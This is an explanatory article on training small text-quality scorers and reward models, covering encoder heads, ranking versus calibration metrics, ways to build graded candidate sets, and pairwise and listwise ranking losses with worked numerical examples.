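# Training text-quality scorers with ranking losses and distilling them into small models with a fixed scale

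## What a text-quality scorer is and what its number means

A text-quality scorer is a model that reads a text and rates its quality with a single number. The text is often a response to a prompt, such as an answer to a question or a summary of an article. The scorer then reads the prompt too, because a good answer to one question may be useless for another. Developers use scorers to grade what language models write, to choose training text for new models, and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. These jobs can require millions or billions of scores, so developers want small scorers that need little compute.

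The meaning of a text-quality score depends on how the developer trained the scorer. A score of 0.7 may mean that human raters would give the text about 0.7 on the same scale, or only that the text is better than one with a score of 0.6. Many training methods guarantee only the second meaning.

### From text to number

A small scorer usually consists of an encoder and a head. An encoder is a transformer (the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models) that represents each word using the text both before and after it. Google's BERT (2018) is the classic encoder, and ModernBERT (2024) is a later one. Chatbots run on decoders, which read from left to right and write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

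Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PoQ-Judge*, describe a scorer of this kind. The input is one sequence: an opening marker, the prompt, a separator, the response and a closing separator. The encoder turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole sequence, since that position has no word of its own to represent. The head multiplies each entry of this vector by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

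$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the summary vector, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the constant and $s$ is the score. Their largest scorer uses DeBERTa-v3-base as its encoder, which produces vectors with 768 entries, so the head has only 769 of the model's 184 million parameters. Nearly all the computation that distinguishes a good response from a bad one happens in the encoder.

The formula doesn't bound $s$, so the raw score can be −3 or 250. To get a bounded scale, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 5, a developer must squeeze or clip the raw score, or train on labels from that scale and hope that the outputs stay near it. Tian and colleagues trained on labels from 0 to 10.

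Because the prompt and the response share one sequence, the encoder can relate any word of one to any word of the other. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt helps in a related task, where a 210-million-parameter encoder decides whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage, but accuracy on mathematics stayed at 93.9%. A quality scorer usually has no reference answer, so leaving out the prompt would probably reduce its accuracy more.

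Decoders can use the same kind of head. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the standard design for large scorers. The head takes the last token's vector as input, because that is the only position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole text. Encoders have some advantage in speed. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) compared the two on a task of picking one option from a list, and a 380-million-parameter encoder took 29 milliseconds per decision while a 600-million-parameter decoder took 68. The encoder's peak memory use was higher, at 2.8 GiB compared with 2.2 GiB.

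### What scorers are for, and why people want small ones

A developer who compares ten versions of a chatbot on thousands of prompts needs a grade for every response, and a scorer can provide those grades in place of people. Data filtering involves far more text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes using a small scorer of educational quality to filter 15 trillion tokens of web text down to 1.3 trillion. Running the scorer took 6,000 H100 GPU hours.

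A scorer that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is called a reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards responses with higher scores. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, point out that no update can happen until every response has a score. They timed a DeBERTa-v3-large reward model at 19 to 63 milliseconds per response on a laptop's GPU and 336 to 629 milliseconds on its CPU, depending on the software. Writing the responses takes far longer than scoring them, so in RLHF a faster scorer mostly frees hardware for other work.

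The obvious alternative is to ask a large language model for a grade, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models from their vendors' cheaper tiers (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The test used 5,003 rating decisions from seven public benchmarks with human judgments. Jev made all of them in 29 seconds for about six cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much, or roughly $2 to $20, and took 30 to 220 times as long. In 27 accuracy comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. The four in which it was worse all involved graded ratings, the kind of judgment a quality scorer makes.

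That comparison reflects the cost of generating text more than model size. Perplexity's Decider, another model of Jev's type in the same study, was also cheap, though it has 27 billion parameters. The evidence for true small encoders comes from easier tasks. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that, for sorting texts by sentiment and topic, fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family were one to two orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

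Using a small model reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tested 400-million-parameter ModernBERT encoders on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which a reward model must prefer the better of two responses. With one specialist model per domain, the encoders scored 91.2% on reasoning, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 90.6%. On open-ended chat they scored 78.8%, against the larger model's 89.7%. The comparison favors the encoders because they read both responses together and filled in a blank with the number of the better one. Pan also tried the ordinary head on a summary vector, which did worse. However, the blank-filling format can only choose between two texts, not rate one on its own.

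### Order and absolute value

Suppose five responses to one prompt have average human ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A wide scorer gives them exactly those numbers, while a narrow scorer gives them 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both scorers rank the responses in the same order, but anyone who read the narrow scorer's output as a grade would conclude that all five responses were mediocre.

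The narrow scorer orders the responses correctly but gives them the wrong absolute values, which matters only for some uses. A developer who generates five responses and keeps the best needs only the order. Filters that keep a fixed share of the data also need only the order. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes one that keeps only documents above the median on each of three quality scores, and it would keep the same documents if every score were twenty times closer together. A fixed cut-off depends on the absolute values. If the rule is to keep everything above 0.6, the wide scorer passes two of the five responses and the narrow scorer passes none. The German data filter in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses fixed cut-offs, and for coherence and information value it keeps only documents with the highest possible score. If the scorer's outputs bunched in the middle, that filter would keep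 almost nothing.

A reward model's raw score can mean little on its own. Most reward models are trained with ranking losses, which depend on how texts compare with one another, and Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Consistent with this, *RewardBench* found that the size and distribution of scores varied widely between reward models, with few distributions bell-shaped and fewer centred on zero. A score of 2 from one model therefore can't be compared directly with a 2 from another.

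Judges to which this explanation doesn't apply also get the absolute values wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and all three language models rated texts lower on average than human raters did on six of seven sets of graded ratings. If a judge scores every text too low by the same amount, all its scores are wrong but its ranking is still correct.

### Measuring order

Spearman correlation replaces the scores and the ratings by their ranks and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ among $n$ texts, it equals

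$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall correlation is the fraction of all pairs that the scorer puts in the same order as the raters, minus the fraction it puts in the opposite order. Like Spearman correlation, it runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (the same order). If a scorer swaps two neighbours among the five responses, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. The Kendall correlation is then 0.8 and the Spearman correlation is 0.9.

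Neither figure depends on where the swap occurs, although a mistake at the top does more harm when the aim is to find the best response. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines, takes this into account. Let $g_i$ be the human rating of the text that the scorer puts in place $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the ideal order, so a perfect ranking gets 1. Swapping the two best of the five responses lowers NDCG to 0.958, while swapping the two worst lowers it only to 0.995. Some versions use $2^{g_i}-1$ in place of $g_i$, which gives the best texts still more weight.

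### Measuring absolute value

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and rating. It is 0 for the wide scorer and 0.072 for the narrow one. A model that returned 0.5 for every text would have an error of 0.080, so the narrow scorer does only slightly better by this measure, even though it ranks the texts perfectly.

Expected calibration error tests whether a scorer is calibrated, meaning that texts to which it gives a score $s$ receive an average rating of $s$. The procedure sorts texts into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and average rating in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts:

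$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ texts fall in bin $b$, with average score $\bar{s}_b$ and average rating $\bar{y}_b$. The method comes from work on classifiers that output a probability of being right. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use it that way, comparing the predicted probability in each bin with the share of correct answers.

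Calibration error can mislead when used alone. With ten bins of equal width, the narrow scorer has an error of 0.228. With five bins, all its scores land in the middle one, where the average score and the average rating are both 0.5, so the error drops to zero. A model that gives every text the average rating is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless as a scorer. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem with real ratings. On assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, always guessing the same level matched the human label 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did.

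Pearson correlation, the most common figure in papers on scorers, is stricter than a measure of order but looser than a measure of value. It measures how closely scores and ratings follow a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and starting point. The narrow scorer's numbers lie on such a line, so its Pearson correlation is 1. A third scorer returns the square of each rating (0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49, 0.81). Squaring keeps the ratings in order but bends the line, so this scorer is perfect on the rank measures but has a Pearson correlation below 1.

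| Measure | Wide scorer | Narrow scorer | Squared scorer | Change of scores that leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1 | 1 | 1 | any increasing one |
| Kendall | 1 | 1 | 1 | any increasing one |
| NDCG | 1 | 1 | 1 | any increasing one |
| Pearson | 1 | 1 | 0.973 | a linear one with positive slope |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.072 | 0.033 | none in general |
| Calibration error, ten bins | 0 | 0.228 | 0.170 | none in general |

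Tian and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.747 for their DeBERTa scorer. Halving every score would not change this figure, so a user can't rely on it to check whether the scorer's 7 matches anyone else's 7. The figure also averages over very different tasks, with 0.830 on question answering and 0.199 on summaries. Tian and colleagues attribute the low result mainly to their reference values for summaries, which are based on word overlap.

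Errors in a scorer's values are often easier to fix than errors in its ranking. Post-hoc calibration, which adjusts scores after the scorer has produced them, could stretch the narrow scorer's range twentyfold and recover the ratings exactly. But if a scorer ranks two texts in the wrong order, no adjustment that preserves order can correct the ranking.

### Teachers, students and two kinds of pre-training

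Most small scorers get their labels from a larger model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large, accurate model, the teacher, on many texts. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, the teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and the student was a linear regression on the vectors of a small encoder. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant recipe for quality filtering since 2024. The teacher can also be a large scorer with its own scoring head, and the student can then learn to reproduce its raw scores.

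At best, a student model's score measures the same thing as its teacher's. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore checked their teacher, a large language model that labelled about a million answers as right or wrong, against 3,212 human labels and found 97.5% agreement. Quality is less clearly defined than correctness, and a teacher's scores can reflect a narrow definition of it. Idahl and colleagues object that a single score for educational value favours history and science over business and travel, and may be low for a dense legal analysis that would be excellent training material.

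"Pre-training" ordinarily means the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which an encoder such as BERT learns to fill in missing words across a huge body of text. In work on scorers, it often means a later stage that starts from an encoder already trained this way. For example, Tian and colleagues "pre-train" on 45,000 responses with scores from GPT-4 and then fine-tune on 1,400 examples from their own tasks, using mean squared error as the loss both times. Ranking pre-training also comes between ordinary pre-training and the fitting to ratings, but its loss trains the encoder to identify which of several texts is better.

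## Building sets of texts with a known order of quality

Ranking pre-training needs graded candidate sets, each containing several texts for the same prompt, sorted into known quality levels. Because ranking pre-training is meant to save the cost of human ratings, the developer needs to order the texts without paying people to rate them all. Often the developer can infer the order from where the texts came from. For instance, a reply to a different question is almost certainly worse than a reply to the question at hand. Otherwise the order has to come from readers' votes or an automatic judge.

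### Responses of known type

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) presents DailyDialog++, a dataset of everyday English conversations. Each of the dataset's 11,429 contexts (the conversation so far) comes with five reference, five adversarial and five random responses.

Annotators wrote the reference responses, and other annotators verified them. Annotators wrote the adversarial responses by reusing words from the context, or related words, in replies that made no sense there. When one speaker doubts that the other can do 30 push-ups, "Watch me do it" is a reference response and "Push up the window and look out for a minute" is an adversarial one. Two more annotators removed or rewrote anything borderline. Random responses come from other conversations and take almost no work. Annotators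 checked 500 of them and agreed that 95% were irrelevant.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation*, treat the three types as levels, with random responses at the bottom, adversarial ones in the middle and reference responses at the top. If a set has $L$ levels with $K$ texts in each, the number of pairs that cross levels is

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\,K^2$$

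With three levels of five responses each, every context yields 75 pairs of responses from different levels. The annotators confirmed that both kinds of bad response are irrelevant, which supports the 50 pairs that rank a good response above a bad one. The other 25 pairs rank an adversarial response above a random one, and no annotator made that comparison. An adversarial response stays closer to the topic, but some readers may find a response that garbles the conversation worse than an unrelated one.

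The difference in length is another weakness. Reference responses average 10.1 words and adversarial ones 13.8, so a scorer could get many pairs right by preferring the shorter text.

The case for including both kinds of bad response is strong. Sai and colleagues trained several scorers on different mixtures and measured how often each correctly classified responses as relevant or irrelevant. The scorers included DEB, a BERT model with extra training on Reddit conversations, and BERT+DNN, a small network on top of fixed BERT vectors.

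| Scorer | Bad responses in training | Accuracy, reference vs random | Accuracy, reference vs adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| BERT+DNN | random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT+DNN | adversarial | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| BERT+DNN | both | 73.9% | 86.6% |

A scorer trained with only random responses as negative examples probably learns to check for a shared topic, which adversarial responses also have. Training on even a few adversarial responses helps. When Sai and colleagues added them for just 100 contexts, the share that DEB correctly rejected rose from 45.6% to 70.9%.

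Few datasets have hand-written bad responses. *DRE* (2025) describes having GPT-4 write five good and five adversarial responses per context for two datasets that lack them. This is much cheaper than writing them by hand, but the order of quality is correct only if GPT-4 followed its instructions.

### Deliberate degradation

A developer can also write worse versions of a good text. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, did this with e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset in which people explained why one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). The human explanation is the top level, and fixed templates supply the four levels below it. For the premise "A man is playing guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "A musician is performing", a set could look like this:

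| Level | Explanation | Range of base score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance. | 0.70–1.00 |
| Good | The premise entails the hypothesis because they convey compatible information. | 0.50–0.85 |
| Fair | The premise supports the hypothesis. | 0.30–0.70 |
| Poor | This is a contradiction because the premise and hypothesis are different. | 0.10–0.50 |
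| Nonsense | The quantum mechanics of penguin migration patterns suggest umbrella distribution. | 0.00–0.30 |

A program draws each explanation's base score at random from its level's range and then adjusts it. It adds 0.05 if the explanation names the correct label, 0.03 if it uses reasoning words such as "because", and 0.02 if it shares enough words with the two sentences. It subtracts 0.10 from a gold or good explanation of fewer than 15 words, and 0.30 from gibberish at any level above nonsense. It then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

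The attraction is that every prompt gets texts from the whole range of quality, at no cost in human labour. Existing datasets often lack that variety. When Bailleux and colleagues grouped three of them by premise, every text in a group had the same label, and NDCG was exactly 1. This follows from the formula. If every text has the same rating $g$, the order makes no difference:

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i g/\log_2(i+1)} = 1$$

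If all the texts in a group have the same rating, any scorer, even a random one, gets a perfect result on that group. Spearman correlation reveals the problem because it is undefined when all the ratings are equal.

A model can also recognise templates without judging quality. Every fair explanation of a supported hypothesis consists of the same five words. When the score ranges of the levels didn't overlap, NDCG and Spearman correlation were both 1.000, and Bailleux and colleagues labelled that version "too easy". Four decoders with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters also reached 1.000 on both measures. Easy memorisation of a handful of fixed sentences is a simpler explanation for the high scores across model sizes than the one Bailleux and colleagues give, which is that good data matters more than scale.

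The remedy is to let the score ranges overlap. Before the adjustments, a fair explanation randomly receives a higher score than a good one about one time in seven. Across three datasets, between 54% and 78% of the sets contain at least one such reversal, and in one comparison the overlap lowered the Spearman correlation to 0.874. Drawing scores at random adds noise to the labels without making quality harder to judge. For example, "The premise supports the hypothesis" is no better an explanation when its randomly drawn score is 0.69. In a manual analysis of 100 ranking errors, Bailleux and colleagues attributed 45% to the overlap.

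The adjustments also make the labels depend on surface cues. The gold explanation in the table is ten words long, so it loses 0.10 for brevity, while a weaker explanation can gain 0.03 by containing "because". Nobody checked whether readers would agree with the results. Bailleux and colleagues say that the order of the lower levels is "fixed by design, not by human judgment". Their appendix on human validation measures how well models reproduce the constructed order and involves no new human raters.

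### Votes and replies

Online discussions are a free source of human judgments. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012 to train DialogRPT, a set of models that predict which replies people will like. For each comment, they recorded the number of direct replies, the length of the longest conversation that followed, and the upvotes minus the downvotes.

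A model trained to predict these vote counts would partly learn which topics are popular, because a few threads receive most of the votes, early comments get more attention than late ones, and a dull comment in a busy forum can get more votes than a good one in a quiet forum. Comparing comments that had the same audience removes much of this effect. If a comment's votes are roughly its quality times the size of its audience, the votes put two such comments in the right order, even though neither count measures quality on its own.

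Gao and colleagues therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted no more than an hour apart. The winner in each pair had to lead by a minimum margin, and a reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser. This gave them 133 million training pairs.

The order still depends on what the developer counts. The Spearman correlation between net upvotes and direct replies was only 0.35, so the two counts would often rank the same comments differently. Questions tended to start long conversations, whether or not they were good replies.

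*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied stricter rules to pairs of short stories from a Reddit forum where many people write for the same prompt. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the one with more upvotes had to have a clear lead and be the newer of the two. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so a newer one that overtakes it has probably done so on merit.

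Even then, always choosing the longer story would have been right for 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 for training. They then tested the rules by training one-billion-parameter scorers on less strictly filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the scorer usually chose the longer story. Both did worse than a scorer trained on the 43,827 pairs.

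### Order from a metric or a judge

When each prompt has a reference text, a developer can order other texts by how closely they match it. He, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Metric-guided Distillation*, used this method for the task of writing a sentence from a few given words. They ranked candidate sentences with metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, and trained a BERT model to reproduce the ranking. Training the model on the order worked better than training it on the metric's exact scores.

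Word overlap works well for tasks where a good sentence has to contain given words. It works badly for conversation, where two good replies may have no words in common. On DailyDialog++, Sai and colleagues found that one version of BLEU, with a single reference, distinguished relevant replies from random ones only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language-model judges need no reference. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of two web texts was better on a given criterion, such as educational value. They collected 250,000 comparisons for each of four criteria, presenting every pair in both orders. To turn comparisons into ratings, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

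$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers text B to text A, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the texts' ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 2 for B gives 88%. Training adjusts the ratings to make the judge's choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so they have no natural zero.

Wettig and colleagues preferred pairwise comparisons to individual grades because the judge seemed better at comparing. They ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5-turbo do the same. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10. This test was small, covered one criterion and used an old model. In another check, with 1,600 clearer pairs per criterion, the judge agreed with the researchers on over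 97% of pairs for three criteria and 92% for the fourth.

Cost is now a much weaker reason to avoid comparing texts in pairs. *DataMan* (2025) argues for grading texts one at a time because comparisons cost too much and handle small differences badly. However, *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a stable ranking from seven comparisons per document, or about 3,500 for 1,000 documents, whereas comparing every pair in both orders would take 999,000. *Edu-QuRating* cut the number of calls to the judge by a factor of 20 by reading the probabilities it assigned to the answers "A" and "B" instead of asking repeatedly. It also found almost no benefit from more than 200,000 training pairs.

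Texts of similar quality remain hard to compare, but inconsistent verdicts on them may affect the final ranking less than expected. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small language models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They presented each pair in both orders and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict for only 22% of all pairs, yet its final ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on pairs far apart in quality had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, while consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56,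 which was not statistically significant.

Many developers discard disputed pairs. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), on a model that ranks products for shopping searches, describes keeping a pair only when judges from two model families agreed in both presentation orders. In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined four quality raters whose scores had different scales. They had each rater vote on which of two texts was better and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. A small encoder trained on the votes reproduced over 93% of held-out labels. Such filters make the labels cleaner, but they mostly remove close pairs, so the scorer has few examples of fine distinctions to train on. The DailyDialog++ results suggest that this could hurt its performance on harder texts.

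*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M3, used as a judge, named no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually answering that both texts were bad. This left the resulting ratings close together. Dividing ratings into levels by percentile, as *Introspective X Training* does, hides this compression because the top 15% of documents always get the highest level, even if the whole collection is poor or nearly uniform.

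Like any student model, the scorer also learns its judge's standard of quality. The best *Edu-QuRating* scorer agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of held-out comparisons, but that figure involves no human opinion. When the scores were the only reward for training a chatbot, another judge preferred the new responses 78% of the time for teaching quality but only 41% of the time for following instructions. The scorer rewarded good teaching material whether or not the response did what the user had asked.

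*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compares 14 models that rank search results, three of them trained on language models' preferences. Those three came last when scored against the relevance labels of one standard benchmark, but two of them came first and second on a metric built on a language-model judge. The benchmark's labels may be wrong, but the judge may also give higher scores to models trained on the preferences of similar judges.

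### Auditing a graded set

A developer can find most of these faults before training the scorer:

1. Remove every set in which all the texts have the same level. Then shuffle the remaining sets and compute NDCG, because chance alone gives a high figure. Five texts with ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.84 in random order.
2. Try to predict the order from length alone, from word counts, and from the responses without their prompts. If the levels differ only in relevance to the prompt, a model that can't see the prompt should do no better than chance. When a crude predictor does well, rebalance the set, as Fein and colleagues did for length.
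3. Leave one kind of bad text out of a trial run and test on it. A large drop in accuracy, like DEB's on adversarial responses, means that the set teaches the model to recognise particular kinds of text.
4. If a judge supplied the order, repeat a sample of comparisons with the texts swapped. Changed verdicts on close pairs are normal, but frequent changes on distant pairs are a reason to replace the judge. Count ties and refusals too.
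5. Show people about 100 pairs from each two neighbouring levels, without the labels. That many pairs gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. If people split evenly, merge the two levels. Keep these pairs out of training, so that they can later serve as a test that doesn't depend on the source of the labels.

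## The ranking losses, and how they compare with regression

Once the texts for each prompt have a known order, the developer chooses a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is how much the loss changes when that score rises slightly, and training moves the score in the direction that lowers the loss. Regression uses mean squared error, a pointwise loss, which measures the error on each text separately. Ranking losses compare texts for the same prompt, either two at a time (pairwise) or as a whole set (listwise).

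### Losses on pairs

Suppose text $i$ is better than text $j$. The margin ranking loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m-(s_i-s_j)\bigr)$$

where the margin $m$ is a lead that the developer picks. While the better text leads by less than $m$, the gradient is −1 for its score and +1 for the other, so training pulls the two apart at a constant rate. Once the lead reaches $m$, the loss and the gradient are both zero. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists this loss, with a margin of 1, as the objective of RankSVM, an early ranking method.

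RankNet, which Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, presents as the basis of a family of ranking methods, replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve:

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr)$$

If the better text has a raw score of 2 and the worse one a raw score of 1, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})=0.313$. If both scores rise by 100, the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.313. The gradient for the better text is

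$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}$$

and the gradient for the worse text is the same number with a plus sign. In the example they are −0.27 and +0.27. If the scorer had the pair the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.313 and the gradients −0.73 and +0.73, so mistakes get larger corrections than correct pairs do.

RankNet's loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed preference. Papers on reward models usually call it the Bradley-Terry loss. This reading shows where the scores settle. If a share $p$ of judgments prefer text $i$, the loss is lowest when

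$$s_i-s_j=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If every judgment favours the same text, widening its lead always lowers the loss a little further, so no lead is large enough. With margin ranking, however, the best lead for a single pair is exactly $m$ whether 51% or 99% of judgments favour the better text, so the scores lose all information about how clear the preference was.

A third pairwise loss works on distances and needs no scoring head. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained one version of their machine-translation scorer with a triplet margin loss. An encoder turns the source sentence, a human reference translation, a better machine translation and a worse one into vectors. With the source vector $a$ as the anchor, the loss is

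$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,h^+)-d(a,h^-)+\epsilon\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the better and worse translations, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. A second term uses the reference as the anchor. While a term is positive, its gradient moves the better translation towards the anchor and the worse one away from it. The term reaches its minimum of zero when the better translation is closer by at least $\epsilon$.

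COMET scores a new translation by taking the harmonic mean $f$ of its distances to the source and the reference, then returning $1/(1+f)$. For example, distances of 1 and 3 give $f=1.5$ and a score of 0.4. The score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.4 need not match a human rating of 0.4, because training used only differences between distances.

COMET's ranking version beat both of its regression versions on seven of eight language pairs with English as the source, but the versions differed in training data as well as loss. The ranking version was trained on ratings from earlier years of the competition that supplied the test, while the regression versions were trained on other kinds of ratings of other texts.

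### Losses on whole lists

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that pairs are the wrong unit because ranking concerns a whole list, and introduced ListNet. ListNet turns the ratings $y_i$ of all the texts for a prompt into shares that sum to 1, does the same with the scores, and compares the two sets of shares:

$$P_y(i)=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},\qquad P_s(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad L=-\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_s(i)$$

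Ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 become shares of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The gradient for each score is $P_s(i)-P_y(i)$. If the scorer initially gives all three texts the same score, each has a predicted share of 0.33, and the gradients are −0.17, +0.03 and +0.15. Training raises the first score, lowers the last and barely moves the middle one.

The loss is lowest when the two sets of shares are equal, which requires $e^{s_i-s_j}=e^{y_i-y_j}$ for every pair. The optimum is therefore

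$$s_i=y_i+c$$

with the same constant $c$ for all texts in the list. ListNet fits the spacing of the ratings as well as their order, so it uses much more information than RankNet, which sees only which text is better.

The scale of the labels matters for the same reason. Fainzilber and Plavner (2026), in *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers*, ranked up to 20 medical procedures per patient query and labelled them 20, 19 and so on down to 1. If those labels are not rescaled, the formula gives the top three procedures 95% of the total share. Labels from 0 to 1 spread the shares almost evenly.

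Some work uses the name ListNet for a different loss. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) divides each rating by the sum of the ratings, without exponentiating them first. The optimum is $s_i=\log y_i+c$, so the scores of texts rated 1 and 0.5 are as far apart as those of texts rated 0.5 and 0.25, and the score of a text rated 0 falls without limit. A developer who wants to keep the original spacing of the ratings should check which version a library implements.

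NDCG itself can't serve as a loss. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, point out that such measures depend on the scores only through the sorted order. A small change in a score usually leaves the order alone, so the gradient is zero, and where two texts swap places it is undefined. Their answer, LambdaRank, skips the loss and defines the gradients directly. For each pair, it multiplies the RankNet gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two texts would cause:

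$$\lambda_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}$$

For five texts rated 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and already in the right order, swapping the top two lowers NDCG by 0.042, while swapping the bottom two lowers it by 0.005. If both pairs have the same score gap, LambdaRank pushes the top pair apart about eight times as strongly. LambdaLoss, a later version, multiplies the RankNet loss itself by the change in NDCG. As with RankNet, neither method has a finite optimum for a fixed order, so the score gaps can keep growing.

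ApproxNDCG replaces each text's place in the ranking with a smooth estimate:

$$\hat{r}_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{(s_i-s_j)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=1$, the scores 2 and 1 give estimated places of 1.27 and 1.73 instead of 1 and 2. Using these estimates in the NDCG formula makes it smooth, with a usable gradient. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between correctly ordered scores grow, but the gradient becomes tiny once the gaps are several times $\tau$.

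### Shift invariance

The table shows each loss for two texts with ratings of 1 and 0.5.

| Loss | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 102 and 101 | Scores 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin ranking, margin 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RankNet | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| ListNet | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.882 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| ApproxNDCG, as 1 − NDCG | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Mean squared error | 0.625 | 10,151 | 5.625 |

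Adding 100 to both scores changes only the squared error. In every ranking loss the scores appear only as differences, and a constant cancels out of a difference. ListNet's formula hides this, but the constant there multiplies the top and bottom of each share by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{s_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

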